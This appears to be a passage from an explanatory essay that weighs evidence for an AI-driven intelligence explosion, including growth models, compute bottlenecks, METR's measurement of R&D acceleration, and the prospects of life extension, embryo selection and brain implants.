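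Whether growth amounts to a singularity therefore depends on how high the curve rises before it levels off. Suppose that in the example with k = 1.5, a physical limit stops growth at I = 16. Civilisation would reach the limit in year 30, compared with year 55 under exponential growth. That is sooner, but perhaps not an abrupt change in the human condition. If the limit were a million, nearly all of the growth would happen in the last few years before year 40, and "singularity" would be a fair description.

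### Do researchers improve faster than problems get harder?

The exponent k is hard to interpret directly, because intelligence has no natural unit. Economists who study innovation divide it into two effects that work against each other. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, whose authors include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, apply this approach to AI software:

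dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of research work going into it. The number β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed workforce, each doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β. The number λ measures how much extra researchers contribute. Each doubling of the workforce multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, and λ is below 1 if researchers tend to duplicate one another's work.

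If all researchers are human and their number stays the same, growth is slower than exponential because ideas get harder to find. Steady exponential progress requires a workforce that keeps growing. Once AI does all the research, better software makes the workforce larger or more capable, so Chan and colleagues assume that E rises in proportion to A. The equation becomes dA/dt = c · A^(1+λ−β), which is the growth equation again with k = 1 + λ − β.

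Progress therefore accelerates only if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β is greater than 1. The economists call r the returns to research effort. Suppose λ is 0.8, so that doubling the workforce makes progress 1.74 times as fast. If β is 1, the same doubling of software quality makes progress twice as hard, and growth slows by 13%. If β is 0.5, progress gets only 1.41 times as hard, and growth speeds up by 23%. This condition is a numerical version of Bostrom's requirement that intelligence grow faster than the difficulty of improving it. Good omitted it when he wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

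Chan and colleagues also calculate how long an explosion might take to build up, using averages from earlier estimates, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months.

That figure depends on the difference between λ and β, whereas the condition for acceleration depends only on their ratio. If both numbers were half as large, r would be the same but the tenfold speed-up would take about 32 months. Halving them may be reasonable, because a λ of 1.40 implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress, which would leave no room for duplicated effort.

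Automation could also produce a burst of progress even if r is below 1. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models produce, each day. An AI system used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks of up to one working day. If expert-level AI needed no more tokens than that, OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. That would speed up research immediately, but with r below 1 the speed-up would fade as the easier problems ran out, and the loop would never sustain itself.

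### When people still do part of the work

Treating the workforce as a single quantity assumes that enough mediocre researchers can replace an excellent one. Vinge questioned this in 1993. He distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-level mind that runs very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a qualitatively better mind. He asked whether a dog's mind running at high speed for a thousand years would produce any human insight.

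Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore replaces the single quantity with two. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work a given amount of computing power produces on those tasks. If the number of chips and human researchers is fixed, an explosion requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough.

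Suppose AI does 90% of research tasks instantly and for free, and human researchers all move to the remaining tenth. If every task is essential and none can replace another, total research can rise to at most ten times its original level. Economists call this the Baumol effect, in which the activity that improves most slowly limits the rest. The ceiling is much higher if extra work on one task can partly make up for less work on another. With Tadepalli's preferred value for this substitution, it is more than 360 times the original level. His range of plausible values includes both cases, so the size of this obstacle is very uncertain.

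Improving capability alone fails for a different reason. If AI learns new tasks but does not become more efficient to run, the same chips have to cover more tasks, with less computing power for each. The automated workforce does not grow, so it cannot keep up as ideas get harder to find.

Tadepalli expresses both requirements as returns that must exceed 1:

- efficiency returns: λη/β
- capability returns: λμ/((1 − σ)β)

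When the level of technology rises by 1%, efficiency rises by η% and the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks by μ%. σ measures how far tasks can substitute for one another. The lower of the two returns eventually determines the pace. If η is 1, the first requirement matches Chan and colleagues' condition that λ exceed β. On Tadepalli's baseline figures, the efficiency returns are just above 1, while the capability returns are well above it.

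In this model, the share of tasks done by humans keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. An explosion can still happen if it shrinks fast enough. A singularity therefore does not require complete automation, although earlier work often started by assuming it.

### Experiments, data and time

Tadepalli's model leaves out researchers' need to test their ideas. Testing a new way to train AI uses a lot of computing power, so many automated researchers might spend most of their time waiting for chips.

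*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows that the answer depends on whether extra thinking can replace experiments. If it can do so easily, an explosion from software alone looks possible. If the two are complements, each of limited use without the other, a fixed stock of chips limits how much research can be done, however many researchers there are. An explosion would then require each discovery to make the next one enough easier, and if discoveries did that, human researchers could have started an explosion without AI.

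Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, think there are ways around the limit. Better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past, so the same chips could do more and more.

This reply works only if small experiments remain informative. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments of the old size, but it can also train a model as capable as one that previously needed twice the computing power. If experiments must grow in proportion to the new model to reveal what works, the laboratory can run no more useful experiments than before. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this problem and consider the question open, though they note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models to large ones.

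Training data could run short as well. Text from the internet is growing too slowly to support the current rate of progress beyond 2028, according to estimates that Chan and colleagues cite. In mathematics and programming, AI systems can generate their own attempts and learn from automatic checks of which succeed. AI research also offers many quick tests of this kind, whereas biology often requires slow and expensive laboratory work. An explosion could therefore produce systems far better at designing AI than at curing disease.

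Time may be the hardest limit to overcome. Training a leading model from scratch can take three months or more. If no cycle of improvement could be shorter than that, ten cycles would take at least two and a half years, however good the researchers were. Progress could still accelerate if each cycle brought a larger gain than the last, but it could not follow the curve for k = 1.5 to its end, because the doublings there take days and then hours.

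Developers might avoid the wait for a new model to train by repeatedly improving an existing one, or shorten it by using more efficient algorithms. However, a developer who uses an efficiency gain to finish training sooner cannot also use it to train a more capable model. Nobody yet knows how much either method could achieve.

The delays would be much longer if a singularity came from enhancing people. Users of brain implants might design better implants, as Yudkowsky suggests, but each version would need surgery and medical trials. Genetically enhanced researchers would have to grow up first. The same equation could apply, but with years or decades between improvements.

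### Chips and factories

If software alone cannot sustain the loop, AI might also increase the supply of computing power. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves AI software, designs better chips, or helps to build more chips. The software loop has the shortest delays because a new version needs only training, while chip production has the longest because it requires building factories.

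These loops could drive three kinds of explosion. A software explosion requires only better software. An AI-technology explosion also requires better chip designs, which existing factories can produce. A full-stack explosion requires AI to expand chip production as well, so it depends on industry as much as on science.

Adding hardware weakens the objection about experiments, since the stock of chips is no longer fixed. Davidson and three other economists, whose 2026 work Chan and colleagues summarise, found that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle cause an explosion even if some tasks remained hard to automate. Hardware would be slower to expand, because chip factories take years to build and need specialised machines, electricity and construction workers. Robots would have to take over much of that work before production could grow as fast as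 software does. A full-stack explosion would probably be slower and more visible than a software one, giving governments more opportunities to interrupt it.

### From faster AI research to a changed world

A software explosion could also be too small to count as a singularity. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, guess that one would have about a 60% chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and only about a 20% chance of fitting more than ten years into one. The size depends heavily on how far software is from its physical limits, which their model treats as a separate input from the returns to research. High returns would achieve little if the limits were close.

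Even generally superhuman AI might not transform other technologies quickly. Chan and colleagues note that it takes time to run scientific experiments, set up supplies of specialised materials and comply with regulations. A superintelligence might propose a treatment for ageing within days, but researchers would still have to test it on people, who age slowly. It might shorten the trials by finding early signs in the blood that reliably predict lifespan, but confirming that they do would take years. Changes that happen mostly inside computers, such as new mathematics or cyberattacks, would face fewer of these delays and would probably come first.

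## Does the evidence so far point to a singularity?

Researchers have looked for signs of a singularity in data on population and economic output over thousands of years, and more recently in records of how AI companies do their own research. The long-run data show growth speeding up until the twentieth century, when population growth began to slow. The company records show AI research speeding up. Economy-wide statistics have changed much less, and people disagree about whether they soon will.

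### Fitting curves to history

People were extrapolating accelerating trends to infinity before computers existed. In 1904, the historian Henry Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the growth of coal extraction, and he later predicted that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest (Fisher and Severini, *Making AI Inevitable*, 2025).

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted the growth equation, with an exponent above 1, to 2,000 years of population estimates. Their curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed with a little over 8 billion people alive. Their reasoning was sounder than their predicted date. People copy one another's inventions, so a population may grow faster simply because it is larger.

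Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, repeated the exercise with United Nations population figures and the economist Bradford DeLong's estimates of world output, both running from year 0 to 1998, and with stock-market indices. If a quantity is heading for infinity at a certain date, plotting its logarithm against the logarithm of the time remaining should give a straight line. They drew such plots for population with the date set at 2030, 2040 and 2050. All three fitted the later data fairly well, so the data only weakly determine the date.

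When they let the fitting procedure choose the critical date, the population data gave 2078. They then added oscillations that speed up as the critical date approaches, a pattern they had seen in physical systems such as materials about to break. This gave 2052, plus or minus ten years, for both population and output. The narrow margin depends on the oscillations being real, and extra terms nearly always improve a fit to a few dozen noisy points.

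A more serious problem is that population growth had already peaked. In the figures Johansen and Sornette used, it peaked at 2.1% a year in 1970. By 2020 it had fallen to about 1%. They knew about the peak and thought it supported their theory. In their view, a singularity never occurs in nature but signals a change of regime, and a real system departs from the ideal curve shortly before the critical date, so humanity may already have entered the transition. This is possible, but if both acceleration and slowdown support the theory, it is hard to see what would count against it. The theory also leaves open whether the new regime will be machine-driven growth or the end of growth.

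### Growth modes and random histories

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) models economic history as a series of growth modes, each with its own steady exponential rate, rather than as a single accelerating curve. It uses 54 estimates of world product, the value of everything the world produces, going back to 2 million BC. In Hanson's preferred version, the hunting economy doubled every 224,000 years and the farming economy every 909 years, while the industrial economy is approaching a doubling time of 6.3 years. Each mode grew more than a hundred times as fast as the one before.

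If a new growth mode brought a similar jump, the world economy would double every one to two and a half weeks. Hanson's possible dates for its arrival depend on what he assumes the modes have in common. One assumption gives 1976, 1996 or 2072, and another gives 2067, 2075 or 2120.

Hanson also refitted his models using only the data up to 1900, which is a good test. A simple sum of exponentials predicted that world product would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold increase. The version he prefers predicted only a 22-fold increase. That version's parameters also imply that the world economy should have been doubling about every 13 years early in this century, but the doubling that ended in 2019 took 19 years. His figure for the next mode is also based on only three earlier jumps, one of which is from the growth of animal brains to the growth of the human population.

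Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, revisited the accelerating curve and added chance to it. His model treats the record of world product since 10,000 BCE as one of many possible histories, including some in which an epidemic might have delayed the wheel by a thousand years. He can then calculate how surprising each observation is, and most are not very surprising. He estimates that each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%. Starting from the 2019 level, the model's median date for infinite output is 2047, and the chance that output never explodes is about 1 in 10^69.

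Such tiny odds assume that the model's equation is correct, and Roodman does not take the date literally. He notes that both the Industrial Revolution and the relatively slow, steady growth of recent decades were unlikely under his model. The model also leaves out the limited supply of energy. When he simulated an economy that used up its natural resources, output accelerated towards an explosion and then fell to zero, so the same kind of early acceleration can precede a collapse. Roodman concludes that the world economy may be less stable than standard growth theory suggests.

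The fitted dates vary with the data and the formula:

| Curve | Data | Date of infinity |
|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues | Population over 2,000 years | 2026 |
| Hanson, a single curve he tried and rejected | World product since 2 million BC | 2004 |
| Johansen and Sornette, without oscillations | Population since year 0 | 2078 |
| Johansen and Sornette, with oscillations | Population and output since year 0 | 2042–2062 |
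| Roodman | World product since 10,000 BCE | 2047 (median) |

The studies of output are also less independent of the population studies than they look. Because nobody recorded world product in 5000 BC, DeLong calculated his early figures from population, assuming that most people lived near subsistence. Hanson used DeLong's series, as did Johansen and Sornette, so for most of history the output curve largely repeats the population curve.

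For thousands of years, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas, which raised output further. This feedback loop broke in rich countries because extra output no longer leads to more children. It could start again if something other than a growing population increased the number of researchers, and AI might do that. History supports the idea that such a loop can accelerate growth, but we can't infer from it whether AI will restart the loop.

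### Economic tests

The economist William Nordhaus looked for more direct signs in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). He reasoned that a singularity driven by computing depends on how easily computers can replace other inputs. If they can replace them easily, firms will use more computers as they get cheaper, capital owners will receive a growing share of income, and growth will speed up. If computers are of little use without workers, buildings and materials, falling computer prices will soon stop adding much to growth.

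Nordhaus devised a set of tests for whether a singularity is approaching, such as whether productivity growth and capital's share of income are rising. Most of the tests came out negative. Where a trend pointed towards a singularity, it was so slow that the threshold lay about a century or more away. His data predate the wide use of large language models, so the results may be out of date, but the tests are still useful because anyone can repeat them with new figures.

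A newer statistical study, *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026), is even less favourable to acceleration. It compared two descriptions of productivity growth. In the usual one, productivity rises by a similar percentage each year. In the additive one, it rises by a similar amount each year, so the percentage shrinks. For example, an economy that gains 2 points a year grows by 2% when productivity is 100, but by 1% when it is 200. The additive description fitted the data better across countries and periods, and it also matched professional forecasts more closely.

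If this is right, even steady exponential growth is too optimistic a baseline. But productivity statistics come from a period when people did nearly all the research, so they cannot show what happens when machines do it.

### AI doing AI research

AI companies now use agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, throughout their research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes this in detail. By mid-August, agents were running for the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in its research organisation, up from less than one before June. The number of experiments per active experimenter was also the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025.

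Neither number measures how much faster research is going. Agents can run for hours without producing anything useful, and researchers had much more computing power for their experiments than in 2025. Success rates are more informative. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them, and sorted the tasks by how long a person would need. Success generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

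The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that in October, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided. Udinmwen reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) that the results varied greatly with the kind of work. Agents succeeded in 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model.

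Success rates may understate or overstate how fast agents are improving, because the set of tasks was not fixed. Researchers probably hand over harder work as agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. They may also learn which tasks to keep for themselves, making the progress look greater than it is.

It is harder to find out whether research as a whole has sped up. Counting code can mislead, because slower work such as deciding what to test can still limit the pace of research. Thomas Kwa of the AI evaluation organisation METR makes a similar argument about strict bottlenecks outside coding, though some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

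Surveying the researchers also has problems. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report and concluded that it provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

### METR's study of Anthropic

The best independent evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, METR staff examined Anthropic's data on unreleased models, training compute and headcount, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI created to combine results from many benchmarks into one score.

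Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

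*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. These are the most important findings for a singularity, but outsiders can't easily check them because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

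The result also depends on models the public cannot use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at released models could see a jump with one model and otherwise no change of pace. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion.) The acceleration is clearer with internal models included.

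Anthropic's safety policy sets the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but not on this study, thinks the company has already crossed it. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra adds that a naive extrapolation would give superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

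The main question is whether the speedup compounds. A doubling of research speed could be the start of a singularity or a one-off gain from automation. In Chan and colleagues' model, automation can produce a burst of progress that fades as problems get harder. To tell the two apart, we would need to see whether the better AI systems produced by this faster research speed it up again by at least as much, which one measurement covering about a year cannot show.

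### Benchmarks and real work

Another weakness of the index is that it measures tasks with clear answers. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares forecasts based on benchmarks with OpenAI's and Google's data on real work inside their companies. One benchmark-based estimate implied that the best AI systems in September could do tasks that take a person 26.7 hours, with 80% reliability. That is 133 times the figure of about 12 minutes that Naam derives from OpenAI's data, and the gap had been growing.

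This is a strong objection to reading benchmark charts as descriptions of everyday work. But the 12-minute figure is easy to misread, because the same generation of agents completed nearly half of tasks at least ten times as long, by OpenAI's count. Reliability apparently falls slowly as tasks get longer, so requiring 80% success gives a very short time, while requiring 50% would give a much longer one. An agent that fails half the time can still be useful if someone can check its work quickly and discard the failures, but it is much less useful if checking takes as long as doing the task.

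METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) recognise part of the problem in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, where they also warn that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. This leaves a good deal of room for interpretation when the measurements matter most.

### Why has the wider economy changed so little?

By late 2026, the wider economy showed no acceleration comparable to what METR found at Anthropic. The United States did not have mass unemployment, most businesses there had not yet adopted AI, and output growth in rich countries was nowhere near explosive.

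The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI is "normal" in the sense that its effects will take decades to unfold and people and institutions will stay in control of the process. They still consider it important, and compare it with electricity and the internet. They separate the invention of new AI methods from the development of useful products, and both from diffusion, in which people and organisations adopt the products and change how they work.

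New technology spreads slowly for reasons that better AI does not remove. A hospital has to establish that a system is safe, decide who is liable for its mistakes and retrain staff. Factories took about forty years to get the full benefit of electricity, because owners first had to replace buildings designed around a central steam engine. On this view, a sudden jump in what AI can do in a laboratory would change the economy only gradually.

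People who expect a singularity can accept nearly all of this history. They reply that economic effects lag behind capabilities, so weak statistics in 2026 are consistent with a rapid change about to begin as well as a slow one already under way. They add that early intelligence explosions would take place inside a few companies, which can adopt their own tools without waiting for hospitals or regulators. And an AI system capable of doing a whole job might spread faster than electricity did, because it could fit into a workplace much as a new employee does, without anyone having to rebuild the workplace.

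The reply weakens the economic evidence against a singularity, but it isn't evidence for one. A lag can explain a missing effect for a few years, but the explanation becomes less convincing the longer capable systems are available without changing output much.

Fisher and Severini argue that disputes of this kind are about the history of technology and how it changes, more than about the technology itself. That was a fair description in early 2025, but it is less so now because METR and the companies have started to measure some of the disputed quantities.

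### Bottlenecks and innovations

A simple model shows how the same technology could lead to stagnation, steady growth or a singularity. Suppose that progress consists of removing one bottleneck after another. Each innovation removes one and doubles the speed of all later work, but it also exposes the next bottleneck, which is harder. Removing the first takes a year. Everything then depends on how much harder each bottleneck is than the last:

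- If it takes three times as much work, each step lasts 1.5 times as long as the one before. Ten steps take 113 years, and growth fades towards stagnation.
- If it takes twice as much work, the extra speed exactly makes up for the extra difficulty. Every step lasts a year, and growth is steadily exponential.
- If it takes 1.5 times as much work, each step lasts three quarters as long as the one before. Ten steps take less than four years, and in theory infinitely many would fit into four.

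This is the growth equation again, but in separate steps. In all three cases the first step takes a year and doubles the speed, so an observer at that point could not tell which case they were in. This is why people who agree about the present can disagree so much about the future. METR's study leaves us in roughly the same position as that observer.

The model also suggests how both sides could be partly right. The next bottleneck may be harder to remove in some fields than in others, and faster thinking helps less with a clinical trial or a planning decision than with a software bug. Software could then follow the third path for a time while most of the economy stayed near the second, at least until AI became good enough at running factories, laboratories and organisations to remove the slower bottlenecks too.

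### What each side should expect next

If a singularity is under way, METR's measure should keep rising from about two without a matching increase in chips or staff, and other developers should show the same pattern. Agents should also take over more of the work they now do least, such as high-level planning, which OpenAI found in September still made up only a minimal fraction of what its agents produced. Later, the acceleration should spread to chip production and to research that depends on physical experiments. Nordhaus's tests would eventually turn positive as productivity growth and capital's share of income rose together.

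If AI is a normal technology, agents should keep improving, but the gain in research speed should level off as the remaining human tasks and the supply of computing power limit it. Adoption should spread unevenly across industries, and productivity growth might match that of earlier technological booms but not far exceed it.

The research measurements should distinguish between these views sooner than the economic ones. If agents were doing most of the work at the leading laboratories by 2028 and progress was still only about twice as fast as before, the case for an explosion driven by software alone would be much weaker. If instead each new generation of models had arrived after a shorter gap and brought a larger improvement than the last, sceptics could no longer dismiss the speed-up as a one-off gain, even if the economic effects were still small.

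## What would have to happen for a transhumanist future?

A transhumanist future requires technology that changes people, because faster AI research would not by itself make anyone live longer or think better. Technology could change people by slowing ageing, selecting or editing genes, acting on the brain through drugs and implants, or copying minds into computers. Bostrom's thresholds for a posthuman condition help measure how far each method is from producing one.

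### Slowing ageing

As people age, damage builds up in their cells and tissues, and the risk of nearly every major disease rises with it. Researchers who study ageing hope to slow or repair this damage instead of treating each disease separately.

Preventing every death before 65 would raise American life expectancy by less than six years. *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026) puts life expectancy at 79.0 years, and an American who reaches 65 can expect to live to 84.7.

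The best evidence for slowing ageing comes from animals. In the better-known experiments, the drug rapamycin has lengthened the lives of mice by roughly 10 to 25%. Scientific American describes the effects of such compounds in laboratory animals as slight. No trial has yet shown that a drug makes healthy people live longer.

A more ambitious method, partial reprogramming, briefly switches on genes that return adult cells to a younger state. In January 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration allowed the company Life Biosciences to begin a first human trial, in patients with optic nerve damage. The trial could show whether the treatment is safe and helps their sight, but not whether it would extend anyone's life.

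### The arithmetic of a 500-year life

If a person's risk of dying stays the same every year, their average remaining life in years is one divided by that risk. A life expectancy of 500 years therefore requires a yearly risk of 1/500, or 0.2%. The table applies this rule to the American death rates that Arias and colleagues report for 2024.

| Age | Risk of dying within a year | Average remaining life if the risk never changed |
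|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0098% | 10,200 years |
| 20 | 0.071% | 1,400 years |
| 38 | 0.196% | 510 years |
| 50 | 0.39% | 260 years |
| 65 | 1.27% | 79 years |
| 80 | 4.6% | 22 years |
| 90 | 13.8% | 7 years |

Bostrom's figure of about a thousand years at a 20-year-old's death rate is close to the result for American men, whose annual risk of death at that age is 0.103%. The risk for women is 0.038%, which would give 2,600 years. The death rate of a 38- or 39-year-old would be low enough to reach the threshold, because Americans' annual risk at that age is about 0.2%.

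Keeping the risk of death at that level is difficult because it doubles about every eight and a half years from the late thirties to 90. A drug that halved the death rate at every age would therefore add only about eight and a half years to most lives. Even dividing the rate by a thousand would undo ten doublings, or 85 years, and life expectancy would be about 165 if the same pattern continued at older ages. To reach 500, medicine would have to stop the risk from rising, for instance by repairing damage as fast as it builds up. It would also have to make old people biologically younger, since an 80-year-old who stopped ageing would live another 22 years on average.

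People also die of causes other than ageing. A disaster that killed a tenth of the population once a century would add 0.1 percentage points to the average yearly risk of death, using up half of the allowance. João Pedro de Magalhães, who studies ageing at the University of Birmingham, thinks that people could live for 1,000 years if medicine eliminated ageing in their cells, and potentially for 20,000, according to Scientific American. An average lifespan of 20,000 years would require a yearly risk of 0.005%, about half that of American 10-year-olds, who have the lowest risk of any age. To reach that level, people would need to have far fewer accidents as well as stop ageing.

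Past gains in life expectancy give little idea of when any of this might happen, because they came largely from preventing infections and other causes of early death, and few such deaths are left to prevent. The latest American increase, 0.6 years between 2023 and 2024, owed more to a fall in accidental deaths than to any other cause. Bostrom (2005) notes in *Recent developments in the ethics, science, and politics of life extension* that life expectancy in the country where people live longest had risen by about three months a year for 150 years. Even if that pace continued, American life expectancy would take about 1,700 years to reach 500.

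Some advocates of life extension hope to reach "escape velocity", the point at which treatments improve fast enough that people's remaining life expectancy stops shrinking as they age. The first treatments would then only need to keep people alive until better ones arrived. In the American figures, the death rate at each age would have to fall by about 8% every year, several times faster than the long-run decline among old people.

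### Choosing and editing embryos

Genetic selection relies on in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors create several embryos outside the body. A laboratory reads the DNA of a few cells from each and calculates a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants on a trait. The parents then choose an embryo with a high score.

*Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019) estimated the benefit of embryo selection by simulating embryos from real people's genomes. Choosing the highest-scoring of five embryos gained about 2.5 IQ points on average over the family mean, but the result for any one child is very uncertain. The researchers also looked at real families with ten children on average. The child with the highest genetic score for height was the tallest as an adult in only a quarter of these families, according to Carmi Lab's *Questions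 and answers on our paper*.

Companies have since begun selling such tests. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, an article on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports a figure of 6 to 9 IQ points for one predictor. It also describes a longevity index from the company Herasight, which says that most customers gain one to four years of healthy life. That would be valuable to a family, but it is at most about 1% of the increase needed to reach a 500-year life expectancy.

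The review *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care* reports that clinics do not offer this screening as standard care and that professional societies have warned it is not ready. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing* found that, even for breast cancer, genetic risk usually differed only modestly between a couple's embryos, and it also recommends against routine use.

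Editing embryos could add genetic variants that neither parent has, whereas selection can only choose among the combinations that the parents produce. In *Heritable polygenic editing*, Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues (2025) expect editing many variants in embryos to become feasible within three decades. They calculate that changing a relatively small number could greatly reduce the risk of conditions such as coronary artery disease.

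An accompanying comment, *Human embryo editing against disease is unsafe and unproven* (2025), describes this as possible in theory, but with considerable risks and uncertain benefits. Scores of countries and an international treaty prohibit heritable editing (*Briefly Noted*, Biopolitical Times).

Current treatments are much simpler. Casgevy, a treatment for sickle-cell disease and thalassaemia, edits a patient's blood-forming cells, so the patient's children do not inherit the change. The New World notes that these diseases are exceptions because each involves a single gene, whereas most common diseases would require many edits at once. Raising intelligence would be harder still. If each edit added a fifth of an IQ point, a gain of 50 points would take 250 edits, and researchers would have to know that each variant caused higher intelligence and was not just correlated with it.

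### How many generations to the cognitive threshold?

Bostrom's cognitive threshold requires a large share of people to be more than two standard deviations above the present human maximum. If intelligence follows a bell curve, the cleverest of about 8 billion people should be roughly 6.3 standard deviations above the average. On the IQ scale, where the average is 100 and a standard deviation is 15 points, that is about 195, which puts the threshold at about 225. If the average rose by 125 points, half the population would be above the threshold.

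The average gain from choosing the highest-scoring embryo is approximately

gain = 15 × i × √(r²/2)

Here r² is the share of the variation in IQ that the score can predict, and the formula halves it because siblings' scores vary less than strangers'. The number i is how far the best embryo is likely to be above the average one. It is 1.16 for five embryos, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred, so going from ten embryos to a hundred increases the gain by only about 60%.

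The sceptical essay *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* puts the accuracy of the scores available when it was written at 4.9%. At that accuracy, the formula gives 2.7 points with five embryos, close to the simulated 2.5. The essay estimates that the accuracy of such scores within families could never exceed 14%, which would give about 6 points with ten embryos. The cost-benefit analysis *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* assumes at least 33% and so gets an upper bound of 9 points.

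| Assumption | Gain per generation | Generations needed | Years, at 30 per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five embryos, 2019 scores | 2.5 points | 50 | 1,500 |
| Ten embryos, sceptical upper bound | 6 points | 21 | 630 |
| Ten embryos, optimistic upper bound | 9 points | 14 | 420 |

All three answers are within a thousand years or not far beyond, but the calculation is very shaky. It assumes that every couple uses IVF and selects for intelligence alone. If one couple in ten did so, the average would rise a tenth as fast, and the increase in the first row would take 500 generations. Selecting for health as well would reduce the gain in intelligence, and Carmi Lab warns that variants associated with higher IQ are also associated with anorexia and autism.

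The calculation also adds the same gain for each round of selection, although the scores were fitted to people alive today. After many rounds, the useful variants would become common, so embryos would differ less, and variants that help in ordinary people might not help in combinations that nobody has ever had. An IQ of 225 has no clear meaning, since the scale ranks people against one another and nobody could be used to calibrate it that high.

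Large biological changes are possible in principle. Modern meat chickens grow to about four times the weight of 1950s breeds at the same age. But breeders could discard the birds that turned out badly, and many of the successful birds have weak legs or hearts.

*Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) concluded that selection alone would probably have significant but not drastic effects over the next 50 years. Laboratory-made eggs could make these effects larger. According to SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*, Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight considers such eggs a priority because they would remove the shortage of embryos.

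If scientists could also make eggs and sperm from embryos' cells, they could breed many generations in a laboratory before any child was born. Fourteen generations at six months each would take seven years instead of 420. But nobody would have grown up in between, so any harmful combination of genes could go unnoticed until the end.

### Drugs and brain implants

Drugs act on the signals between neurons, the brain's nerve cells. Stimulants such as modafinil and methylphenidate improve healthy people's results on some tests of attention and memory, but only slightly and only until the drug wears off. No known drug comes close to the cognitive threshold.

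Drugs could do more to make psychological suffering rare, another of Bostrom's thresholds. He suggests that people might eventually control the brain circuits responsible for well-being and adjust their moods and personalities. Existing antidepressants are only modestly better than a placebo on average, so making suffering rare would also require much better treatments.

Brain implants record neurons' activity, stimulate them, or both. The most impressive results restore abilities that people have lost. In 2024, a team at the University of California, Davis, described a man with motor neurone disease whose implant turned his attempts to speak into text with about 97% accuracy. The implant used 256 electrodes, and he communicated at about 32 words a minute, compared with about 150 in ordinary conversation. In 2025, a trial showed that the PRIMA retinal implant let most patients read letters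 again after an eye disease had destroyed their central vision.

Regulators still treat these devices cautiously. In April 2025, the FDA cleared an electrode film made by Precision Neuroscience for use in patients for only up to 30 days at a time. The film has 1,024 electrodes, whereas a human brain has about 86 billion neurons.

For healthy people, an implant would have to outperform eyes, ears, hands and voice, which already work well and need no surgery. Someone who wants help from a powerful AI system can type a question and read the answer. A faster connection would be worth having only if typing and reading slowed the person down more than understanding the answer did.

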